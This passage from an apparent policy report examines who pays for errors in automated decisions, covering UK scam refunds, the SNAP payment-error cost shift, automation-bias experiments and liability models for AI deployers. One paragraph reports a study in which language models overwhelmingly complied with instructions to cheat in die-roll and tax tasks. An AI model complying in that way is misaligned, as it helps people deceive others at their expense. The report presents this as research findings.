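One objection to refunds is that people who expect their money back will take less care with it. This objection is stronger here than it was for cash machines, because a customer could do nothing about a thief inside her bank but can sometimes spot a fake seller. Some customers might also invent a scam to claim a refund.

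Banks rejected about 3% of claims over the first 18 months, and only 2% in early 2026, because the customer had not taken enough care. The regulator takes these rates as a sign that people have not become significantly less cautious, but they are weak evidence because banks told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, so the rate depends heavily on each bank's policy.

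Confirmed cases of invented scams are rarer still, at 0.2% of claims. A few firms suspect that the true number has risen but lack the proof to refuse payment. American banks faced a similar risk with cash machines and lost little, although bank transfers can be much larger than cash withdrawals.

Public ignorance of the rule is better evidence against the objection. In a survey in January 2025, three months after the rule began, only 24% of consumers knew about it, and people cannot take more risks because of a protection they have never heard of. This evidence will weaken as more people learn of the rule. The rise in purchase scams in 2026 could be due to shoppers becoming careless, but it could also be due to criminals switching to smaller payments that attract less attention from the banks.

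Low awareness also reduces the pressure on banks. Only about half of scam victims seek reimbursement, and a bank pays nothing for a scam that nobody reports.

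## Food stamp error charges on US states

A US state can owe money for paying a family the wrong amount in food stamps, but not for wrongly denying a family benefits altogether. British banks face a similarly one-sided charge, since they must refund customers for scams they fail to stop but pay nothing when they block an honest payment.

Food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) helped 42.4 million people buy groceries in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). State agencies use caseworkers and eligibility software to decide who qualifies and for how much, and the federal government pays for the benefits. When a state overpaid a family, its share of the cost of the error, s in the checking condition, was therefore close to zero unless the federal government charged it afterwards. From October 2027, most states will probably have to pay part of the benefits,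 and their share will depend on how much they pay out in error.

### How reviewers measure errors

Each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Its reviewers reassess each case by interviewing the household and checking its documents. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, report that states reviewed 45,467 cases in 2023, out of 22.2 million households.

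The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the programme, re-examines about a third of these cases and uses the results to adjust each state's figures. Suppose state reviewers find an average overpayment of $20 in the whole sample and $18 in the cases that USDA re-examines, where USDA finds $25. In its simplest form, the formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of State agency program performance* starts with USDA's $25 and adds $2, because the state found $2 more in the whole sample than in the re-examined cases. If the average benefit is $300, the adjusted $27 gives an overpayment rate of 9%.

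A state's *payment error rate* is the sum of its overpayments and underpayments divided by all the benefits it paid. A household that should have received $300 but got $400 or $200 adds $100 to the errors. For fiscal 2026, reviewers ignore errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025).

In June 2026 USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62% of benefits, or $10.1 billion. Most of that was overpayment, at 9.28% of benefits. The rate does not measure fraud. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, attribute most errors to honest mistakes by recipients, caseworkers and programmers. In 2023 state agencies were responsible for more than half of the money overpaid.

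### Wrongful refusals carry no charge

The payment error rate does not count eligible people whom a state refuses or cuts off. Reviewers assess those decisions separately and report a *case and procedural error rate*, which was 43.81% nationally in 2024. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists rates of 18% in Idaho and 82% in Georgia.

The error rate is based on a sample of refusals, suspensions and terminations, and it counts procedural faults, such as a defective notice, as well as wrong decisions. A rate above 50% therefore does not show that a state wrongly denied or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) interprets it. But the rate also misses some people, such as applicants who are refused because they cannot get through by phone for their compulsory interview. FRAC points out that states record these refusals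 as proper.

States pay no financial penalty for a high rate of wrongful refusals, but those above the national average must submit a plan for improvement. Federal law used to give states some financial reason to avoid these refusals. An older version of the U.S. Code's *Administrative cost-sharing and quality control* rewarded states for low payment errors only if they also had few wrongful refusals. Later bonuses rewarded good performance on refusals directly, but Congress abolished them in 2018.

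### The 2025 law

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, sets each state's share of benefit costs by its payment error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual bill for a state that issues $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

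California issued $12.6 billion in food stamps in 2025, with an error rate of 10.93%. At that rate it would owe about $1.9 billion a year, compared with $630 million at 7.9%.

An older, much smaller charge remains in force. It applies only when a state's error rate is clearly above the national average for at least two years in a row, and it equals 10% of benefits multiplied by the amount by which the rate exceeds 6%. A state with $1 billion in benefits and a 12% error rate would owe $6 million under this formula and $150 million under the new one. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that a state can also settle the old charge by investing half of it in better administration, though it may have to pay the other half if its performance stays poor.

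The new charge does not closely track the cost of the errors. The state with a 12% rate would pay $150 million for $120 million of errors. If it cut its rate to 10.1%, it would prevent $19 million of errors a year and save nothing on its bill. A further cut to 9.9% would prevent only another $2 million of errors but save the state $50 million.

The first charges take effect on 1 October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028. For that year, states can use their error rate from either 2025 or 2026. The 2029 charge will depend on the 2026 rate, and later charges will also use the rate from three years earlier. Based on the 2025 rates, 35 states would have to pay a total of roughly $9 billion in the first year.

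States with very high error rates get a temporary exemption, reportedly added to win the support of Alaska's senators. A rate of 13.33% or more in 2025 delays the charge until fiscal 2029, and a rate that high in 2026 delays it until 2030. Alaska, at 23.15%, would owe nothing in the first year. New York reduced its rate from 14.09% to 13.18% and may owe about $1.15 billion as a result. New Jersey more than halved its rate, to 6.86%, and may owe $100 million.

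Chance also affects the bill. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the usual margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points either way, while the middle brackets are only two points wide. On California's 2023 figures, random sampling alone gave the state a 47.5% chance of paying the top share and a 52.1% chance of paying nothing, because its rate was close to the exemption threshold. They argue that good-faith improvements may therefore not reduce a state's bill. Still, once the exemption ends, a state that makes fewer errors improves its odds of a smaller bill. Chance also explains only part of the variation in rates. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, finds that differences between states in 2024 explain 76% of the differences in 2025.

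### What earlier charges did

Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main American cash welfare programme until 1996, had a similar system. The federal government threatened to charge states for overpayments and payments to ineligible families, but not for underpayments or wrongful refusals. Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983) that this encouraged agencies to demand more paperwork and turn away eligible families who could not produce it. Timothy Casey and Mary Mannix, advocates for welfare recipients, made a similar case in 1989 and called the system "one-sided accountability".

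Measured overpayments fell by more than half between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, so the pressure may well have reduced the errors it covered. The evidence on refusals is weaker, because it comes largely from case studies and counts of procedural refusals, and because governments were also tightening welfare rules for other reasons. But the two findings are consistent, since a caseworker who demands another document prevents some overpayments and also keeps some eligible families from getting benefits.

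States have also lowered their reported food stamp error rates by interfering with the reviews. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid the federal government about $7 million to settle Justice Department claims over their quality control, and several other states later reached similar settlements. The department alleged that reviewers, following a consultant's advice, re-examined cases with errors to remove the error or drop the case from the sample. The states had received federal bonuses for their low rates. USDA published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not rely on the states' data. The rate rose from 3.66% in 2014 to 6.30% in 2017, probably in part because the later figure included errors that reviewers had previously hidden.

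States can still save money by dropping awkward cases. Suppose a state's true error rate is 10%, but it fails to finish a tenth of its reviews and those cases contain twice the usual share of errors. Leaving them out lowers the measured rate by about 1.1 points. If the standard error of the state's overpayment rate is one point, the federal adjustment for missing cases adds back only about 0.2 points. Federal auditors also estimate the errors in some unfinished cases, which may make up part of the difference. By law, anyone who knowingly submits false quality control information is barred from federal contracts and grants, but the new charge gives states far more to gain from a low rate than the old bonuses did.

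### Which households a state would rather refuse

Once a state pays 15% of benefits, it saves $45 a month by refusing a household entitled to $300 a month. Its cost share for a wrongful refusal is then below zero, as the Australian government's was for false debts under Robodebt. The federal government pays the other 85%, so the saving may be too small to influence some states.

The error rate itself creates a more mixed incentive. Corinth shows that enrolling a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In a state with a 10% rate, enrolling a family with a $900 benefit and an expected error of $30 lowers the rate, while enrolling a worker with irregular hours, a $100 benefit and an expected error of $25 raises it. The state therefore gains by enrolling people whose circumstances are easy to prove and avoiding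 eligible people whose circumstances are hard to prove.

The formula also favours overpaying slightly. An overpayment of up to $58 does not count as an error, but it increases total benefits, so it lowers the error rate more than paying the correct amount would. Deliberately assigning wrong amounts is illegal, but a state has little reason to look for small overpayments.

### How states have responded so far

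The number of households on food stamps fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. In Arizona it fell by half. The state had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded far more documents. Some applicants said officials told them to get a signed statement from someone confirming that nobody else lived with them. Others could not get through on the phone for their interview or waited months for a decision. Arizona has since stopped requiring proof of who lives in a household unless it has reason to doubt the applicant.

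Illinois and Georgia now make most households prove their eligibility twice as often. In a survey of 39 states, 74% had changed their interviews and added probing questions. These measures can catch overpayments, but each extra step also raises the risk that an eligible family will lose its benefits.

Other responses seem less likely to harm eligible people. Minnesota has set aside $90 million to replace 35-year-old software that makes workers enter the same data several times, according to debtdispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program's Broken Incentive Structure*. Arkansas is buying AI tools to reduce data errors and give caseworkers more time to look for other mistakes. Another state is comparing recipients' incomes with credit bureau data, which could bring the bureaus' errors into benefit decisions.

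It is too early to say whether the charge has reduced payment errors. APHSA (2026), the association of state welfare agencies, points out that the 2025 rates mainly reflect decisions made before the law. USDA will not publish the 2026 rates until the end of June 2027. The figures on wrongful refusals are older, from 2024.

Corinth tested whether the charge explains the fall in the caseload. If it does, caseloads should have fallen most in the states with the most to gain from cutting their error rates quickly. He grouped states by their 2024 error rates.

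| Payment error rate in 2024 | Financial reason to cut errors quickly | Average change in caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Weaker | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | Strong | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | None at first | −7.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that the states facing the biggest immediate bills cut the most people. But it cannot rule out an effect common to all states, as he acknowledges. Georgia had a rate above 13.33% in both 2024 and 2025 and still made families reapply more often. If other exempt states also tightened their procedures, perhaps to prepare for 2030, comparing the groups would miss the effect.

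The same law extended work requirements and removed some refugees from the programme, and a 43-day government shutdown disrupted payments that autumn. The charge probably contributed to Arizona's paperwork demands, since the state had set an explicit goal to cut its error rate below 6%. Nobody has shown how much of the national decline the charge caused.

Congress also made careful checking more expensive for states. Since October 2026 the federal government has paid 25% of administrative costs instead of 50%. A review that takes $20 of staff time now costs the state $15 instead of $10, so k, the cost of a check in the checking condition, has risen by half. Demanding another document may cost the agency less than a review, because the applicant does most of the work.

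### The case for the charge

Supporters argue that states had too little reason to be careful with money that wasn't theirs. *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt, But Necessary Tool* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that the error rate averaged 6.6% from 2017 to 2019, well below the current level. It also argues that the three-year lag gives states time to find the money and a chance each year to reduce later bills. States have much less time to reduce the first charge, because more than three-quarters of fiscal 2025 had gone when the law passed, and new caseworkers often need a year or more of training.

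Overpayments also hurt families. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, which opposes a Senate Republican proposal to delay the charge, points out that states must try to recover overpaid benefits from the households that received them. A family may have to repay money it has already spent on food, even when the agency made the mistake. That is a sound reason to prevent overpayments, but it does not justify leaving wrongful refusals out of the charge, because a refused family gets no money for food.

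A state will probably check payments more carefully if it has to pay for errors, as defenders of the charge argue. But the charge can also make it less careful about refusals, particularly when documents are hard to obtain and offices are short of staff. Corinth suggests dividing errors by the benefits households should have received instead of those they did receive, which would treat overpayments and underpayments alike. To make states also pay for wrongful refusals, Congress would need an error measure that distinguishes eligible people whom a state turned away from ineligible people for whom the only error was a faulty letter.

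## Does bearing the cost make people check better?

The bank refund rule and the food stamp charge both changed who paid for errors, but other things changed at the same time. Regulators were already pressing banks over financial crime, and Congress tightened food stamp eligibility in the same law. Cases such as Robodebt are even harder to learn from because they became known by failing. Agencies that check carefully even though they pay nothing for their mistakes don't prompt royal commissions, so such cases leave them out.

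Published cases can mislead us about whether bearing the cost makes people check better, because who bears the cost also affects which failures get reported. Suppose that 100 deployers bear almost none of the cost of their errors and another 100 bear nearly all of it. Checking collapses at 10 deployers in each group, so who bears the cost makes no difference. Newspapers report eight of the collapses in the first group, because the outsiders who bear the loss complain, but only two in the second, because those deployers fix the problem quietly. Judging by the published cases, shifting the cost to outsiders would seem to make a collapse four times as likely. The bias can also run the other way when losses to outsiders go unreported. For example, newspapers rarely hear from borrowers whom a bank wrongly refused.

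Deployers that pay little for errors also differ from others in other ways. Benefits agencies have claimants who cannot leave and ministers who want savings, and armed forces work in secret. Poor accuracy may even be the reason a vendor pays little, because a vendor that doubts its product has more reason to disclaim responsibility for it.

Experiments largely avoid these problems, because the researcher decides who has something to lose. But most test individual reviewers, so the best evidence on organisations comes from changes in liability law in other fields.

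### What reviewers have to answer for

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew simulated flights, watching gauges and a map while they kept a target centred with a joystick. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed about four of these instructions, although they knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

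These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So people can rely on a machine without rating it highly. The students also did better overall with the aid, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 without it. A deployer that looked only at total scores would have judged the aid a success.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability would help. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Those who had to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of this kind, but those who had to justify only their response times or their tracking did not get the same benefit.

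This result matters for deployers that measure staff mainly by speed or output. A benefits office could hold its caseworkers strictly accountable for how many cases they close without making them check any better. But the students faced an interviewer, not a financial loss, so the experiment is better evidence about social pressure than about money.

Few researchers have repeated the test. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only one other published study of accountability among people supervising automation. That was probably *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students used an automated aid to try to identify enemies in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but the difference disappeared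 among students whom the researchers held accountable.

Professionals have responded less. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposed accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots already answer for their mistakes, and can die from them, so an interview may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this is weak evidence that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

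Merely reminding people of their responsibility may do even less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which telling people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but it did help to show them separate ratings of each candidate rather than a single overall score.

### Paying people to resist bad advice

Money has clearer but limited effects. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, gave 450 people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot that had been set up to be wrong on some of the problems. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20% to 42% with the payments and feedback.

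They also followed the machine's correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. But the experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show what pay alone would have done. Many deployers cannot easily supply that feedback. For example, a loan officer who wrongly accepts a machine's refusal of a loan never gets a message saying so.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of stakes alone. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Some gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second of three versions of the experiment, with 843 people, the researchers restated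 the stakes before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often, an average of 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, and answered more accurately. But they still got about three-quarters of the questions wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost roughly 6 cents a question, while declining every question would have lost them nothing. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in most workplace systems, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%.

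The stake was only ten cents, and a larger one might have had more effect. The participants also had no other evidence to compare with the AI's answer, whereas a caseworker has a file. The experiment therefore tests people's willingness to admit ignorance more than their willingness to investigate.

*Human-AI Complementarity (2025)* suggests that bonuses may improve how people investigate some claims. People checked factual claims made by Google's Gemini chatbot, without help from an AI checker. Bonuses for accuracy did not raise their overall accuracy, but on the claims that an AI checker got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Human reviewers are most useful on those claims, but an organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to keep the bonus.

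### When the loss falls on somebody else

In all these payment experiments, people with money at stake ended up with less money if they checked badly, whereas a caseworker who wrongly suspends a benefit usually loses nothing. A more informative experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same AI advice and have the reviewer bear the loss in one group and a stranger bear it in the other. Such experiments are hard to find.

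Research on delegation comes closer, although it concerns cheating, not checking. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported die rolls that only they could see and were paid more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest.

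The last figure probably exaggerates the drop. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers used the reported rolls instead of these categories. They suggest that people accept dishonesty more readily when they can ask for a result and leave the method to a machine. Similarly, the ministers who approved Robodebt's savings did not have to tell anyone to invent a debt.

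Using machines instead of human assistants also removed a check on cheating. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully when told to, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Köbis and colleagues found similar results in a tax evasion task in which cheating hurt others.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that letting people secretly hand their decisions to a language model did not reduce players' earnings. The design of the task seems to matter more than whether a machine is involved.

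### Liability and care outside AI

For organisations, one of the best tests comes from industrial pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. The decision changed little in regions where appeals courts already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where parents had faced broader liability. They also compared plants that had the same parent company or used the same chemicals.

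Plants whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste onto land over the next five years. They made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. The increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where the ruling would matter most because a parent has to pay only when its subsidiary cannot.

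The main objection is that plants report their own emissions. A company that is less exposed to clean-up costs may report more frankly, which would look like an increase in pollution. Pollution control also fell, so franker reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although plants report those measures themselves too. The study also found no change in operating practices, such as record keeping. Human review of automated decisions may be more like these practices than like equipment, so liability might affect it less than the pollution figures suggest.

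Studies in medicine conflict. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five American states that capped pain-and-suffering damages in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. Preventable hospital injuries gradually became more common there than in comparison states. Because the study had only five states with new caps and relied on hospital records, other changes in care or record keeping could explain some of the increase.

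In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where service members could not sue for negligence but family members treated there could. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, so some of the extra care that liability produces may be wasted. For automated decisions, the equivalent would be a reviewer who demands more documents without catching any more errors.

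Research on police misconduct shows that the person who made a mistake can avoid paying for it even when someone is held liable. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers in 44 large American jurisdictions personally paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases from 2006 to 2011. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. In *How Governments Pay* (2016), she found that many police departments contributed to settlements, but often under budget arrangements that left them little worse off.

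Schwartz measured payments, not conduct, so her figures do not show that officers would behave better if they paid. Officers can also lose promotions or their jobs. But a large settlement is weak evidence that anyone with control over daily practice felt the cost. Akey and Appel's results suggest that how executives are paid also matters, since the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk.

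### Reviewers who cannot do the job

All this evidence rests on the assumption that people could check better if they had enough reason to. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, disputes that in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these algorithms and argued that people often cannot do what the policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and may override correct decisions. In his view, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and move responsibility from the agency to front-line staff.

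If Green is right, raising the stakes for reviewers will produce more blame but few extra corrections. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns that people cannot see. A doctor asked to verify the result cannot do so, however much she stands to lose. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. Htin argues that people inevitably lose focus when they monitor a system that is usually right.

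The EU's AI Act partly recognises this problem by requiring developers to help human overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act (2025)* points out. But awareness may not be enough. The students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid made mistakes, and most still followed it when the gauges showed it was wrong. In a related experiment, crews of two did no better than people working alone.

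People can also become less able to check. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) cites evidence that experienced doctors became worse at finding growths in the bowel after routine exposure to AI. Shaw and Nave also found that when people had only 30 seconds for each problem, accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 52% to 39%, although they followed its bad advice about as often as before. An understaffed office could therefore check badly even if its staff trusted the machine no more than usual.

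Under the checking condition s × p × m × H > k, whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the reviewer's ability to catch errors. In the earlier example, each error does £500 of harm, a check costs £5 and the system is wrong in 2% of cases. A deployer that bears the whole cost of errors, with s at 100%, gains from a check only if m, the chance that it catches an error, is above 50%. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people rejected only 42% of the bad advice they received, even with pay and feedback. A deployer with similar reviewers would do better to drop the check unless it could raise m.

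Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer has no independent evidence or no time to use it, but it fits many of the cases in this report less well. HMRC's payroll search identified eligible families in more than a fifth of its matches. Anyone who read Rebecca Sheppard's letter to the credit bureaus would have had obvious reasons to doubt her debt. Analysts could have compared old and new satellite images of the school in Minab. People could do all these checks, but their organisations had moved the checks, automated them or not allowed time for them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* also describes the research as mixed. It gives examples of operators who caught machine errors and reports that training helped inconsistently.

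An organisation can respond to a low m in ways that a reviewer cannot. It can show staff the underlying data, tell them when they were wrong, give them more time or stop using the system. The bank that built new fraud models after the refund rule responded in this way, as did the American banks that put cameras on their cash machines. A reviewer who faces a penalty but has none of these powers can only try harder or refuse to sign.

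The experiments test people working in a system that somebody else designed, so they provide little evidence about what a deployer would do if it had to pay for its errors. They suggest that raising a reviewer's stakes helps modestly when she has useful evidence and is held accountable for accuracy. The pollution study and the bank refund rule are better evidence about deployers. Both suggest that organisations invest more in preventing harm when they expect to pay for it, but neither shows that they would spend the money on human review. A deployer could also make its staff sign for each decision so that it can blame them for errors.

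## Liability rules for deployers

A court can raise s, the deployer's share of an error's cost, by making the deployer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the affected person. Strict liability makes the deployer pay whenever a victim proves harm, while a negligence rule makes the deployer pay only if it was careless.

In the running example, each error does £500 of harm, and a £5 check catches 80% of errors. The table gives the deployer's average cost per case, assuming that every victim recovers what the law allows and that a negligent deployer pays for the errors a reasonable check would have caught.

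| Error rate | Strict liability, no check | Strict liability, check | Negligence, no check | Negligence, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £10 | £7 | £8 | £5 |
| 1% | £5 | £6 | Nothing | £5 |

At a 2% error rate, checking a case is £3 cheaper for the deployer than not checking under both negligence and strict liability. At 1%, a check costs more than the harm it prevents, so skipping it is not negligent. Under negligence, the deployer then pays nothing and victims bear the losses from every error. Under strict liability, the deployer still pays an average of £5 a case, which gives it a reason to buy a better system or use the current one less.

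### When only the developer can improve the system

A deployer can check a system's output, but often only the developer can make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues model the choice of whether to hold the deployer or the developer liable.

In their model, the user, who corresponds to the deployer, chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option earns him a profit but sometimes causes other people harm that exceeds the profit. He can buy an AI system that recommends one of the options. The system is right when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. He can pay to check a recommendation, and the check exposes a hallucination with a fixed probability. If someone is harmed, the user loses reputation regardless of who pays the damages. Both he and the developer can afford to pay the damages in full.

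A liable user checks exactly when a check is worth its cost to society. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy. The model assumes that buyers cannot see how much the developer has spent, so an improvement would not raise the price, and it would not save the developer any damages because the user pays them.

When the developer is liable instead of the user, the developer does invest in accuracy, though less than would be ideal, but the user risks only his reputation. If that risk is small compared with his profit, he follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

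In the example De Chiara and colleagues plot, a liable user would check the system when it was reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Based on their numbers, developer liability becomes the better rule overall once the baseline technology is reliable about 65% of the time. The developer then raises reliability to about 76%. Nobody checks the system at that level, although checking would still be worthwhile.

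Better baseline technology can make society worse off under developer liability. A user who fears for his reputation may check a mediocre system, then stop once it improves enough that his own expected loss no longer justifies the effort, even though the harm to other people might still justify it. Good checking also weakens a liable developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, an improvement saves the developer only a fifth as much in damages as it would without checks.

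One compromise, which resembles a safe harbour, makes the user pay unless he checked, in which case the developer pays. In the model, this rule leads users to check more than is worthwhile. Some checks can also be useless, because if a court can verify that a user checked but not what he found, a user with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway.

If everyone could observe the system's accuracy, user liability alone would give both parties the right incentives. Reliable public testing would therefore remove the model's main argument against deployer liability.

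### When users trust the system too much

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, assume that users know how accurate a system is. A liable user will then pay more for a better system because it reduces his expected damages. The developer, a monopolist in this model, collects that gain through the price and so invests the right amount, which makes full user liability the best rule.

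The human contributes something the system cannot. For instance, a doctor might use AI to predict whether a patient has cancer, then work out whether that patient would benefit from treatment. The model fixes the user's decision rule in advance: he acts on a favourable prediction unless his own effort shows that acting would bring no benefit. It also assumes that both parties can pay for any harm and that neither has a reputation to lose.

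The case for making deployers fully liable weakens if they overestimate the system's accuracy. In the running example, a check is worth buying when the error rate is above 1.25%. A fully liable deployer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 2% will therefore stop checking. Underestimating the rate by one percentage point matters more when the system is accurate, because it leaves out a larger share of the errors. It leaves out half of them if the true rate is 2%, but only a twentieth if the true rate is 20%.

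Overestimation also distorts the developer's spending on accuracy, which will be too high if users think each improvement is larger than it really is and too low if they think it is smaller.

Moving part of the liability to the developer can help, but not always. It directly weakens the user's incentive to take care, which was already too weak. But if the developer had been overspending on accuracy, it may now build a less accurate system, and users may respond by taking more care. Where users undervalue improvements, shared liability could raise or lower accuracy.

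The evidence on overestimation is mixed. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Obidzinski and Oytana cite evidence of social workers who showed no significant automation bias and radiologists who underused AI predictions. To choose the right split of liability, a legislature would need to know which of these groups a deployer's staff resembled.

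### Victims who cannot sue, deployers that cannot pay

Both models assume that victims collect damages. Suppose a system costs 10,000 people £200 each and an individual lawsuit costs £2,000. Nobody would sue alone, so the deployer would avoid £2 million in damages. A class action costing £300,000 would be worth bringing, as one was for people who received Robodebt demands. Automation may make such actions easier, because a formula that treats everyone the same gives them a common complaint.

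Contracts can block this route by requiring each customer to use private arbitration. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers and allow class actions. But it applies only to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

Courts could instead award more than the harm done. If one victim in ten recovers damages, paying her ten times her loss would raise s, the share of the harm the deployer pays for, to 100%. But the court would have to know how many victims never came forward, and the one who did would receive a windfall. Multiplying damages also doesn't help when nobody can identify the victims, as with refused borrowers who would have repaid.

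A deployer with £1 million in assets can pay for at most a tenth of a £10 million error. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best liability rule would change if either party could not pay, and that regulation in advance might then become necessary. Using an older model, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier suggest making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot.

Compulsory insurance could also cover the shortfall, but it may weaken the incentive to check. In the running example at a 2% error rate, an insurer that can see whether the deployer checks might charge £10 a case without checks and £2 with them. The deployer would then spend £5 on a check to save £8 in premium. If the insurer cannot see whether the deployer checks and charges everyone £6, checking does not lower the deployer's premium.

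Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the loss of caution among policyholders. Insurers can inspect policyholders, make them bear part of each loss or refuse to cover careless ones. But some insurers have encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this approach is most promising for catastrophic accidents and much less so for small risks. Most wrongly stopped benefits and wrongly refused loans are small risks.

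Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Bauer describes exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion makes a wealthy deployer bear its own losses, which may encourage it to check automated decisions. But victims may go unpaid if the deployer doesn't have enough money to compensate them.

### The reviewer as crumple zone

Neither model distinguishes the deployer from the employee who checks the automated decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish does in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

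After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for charging the company, though it settled with the victim's family. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been neglecting the road, but Uber had designed a job that consisted largely of watching a car that seldom required her to intervene.

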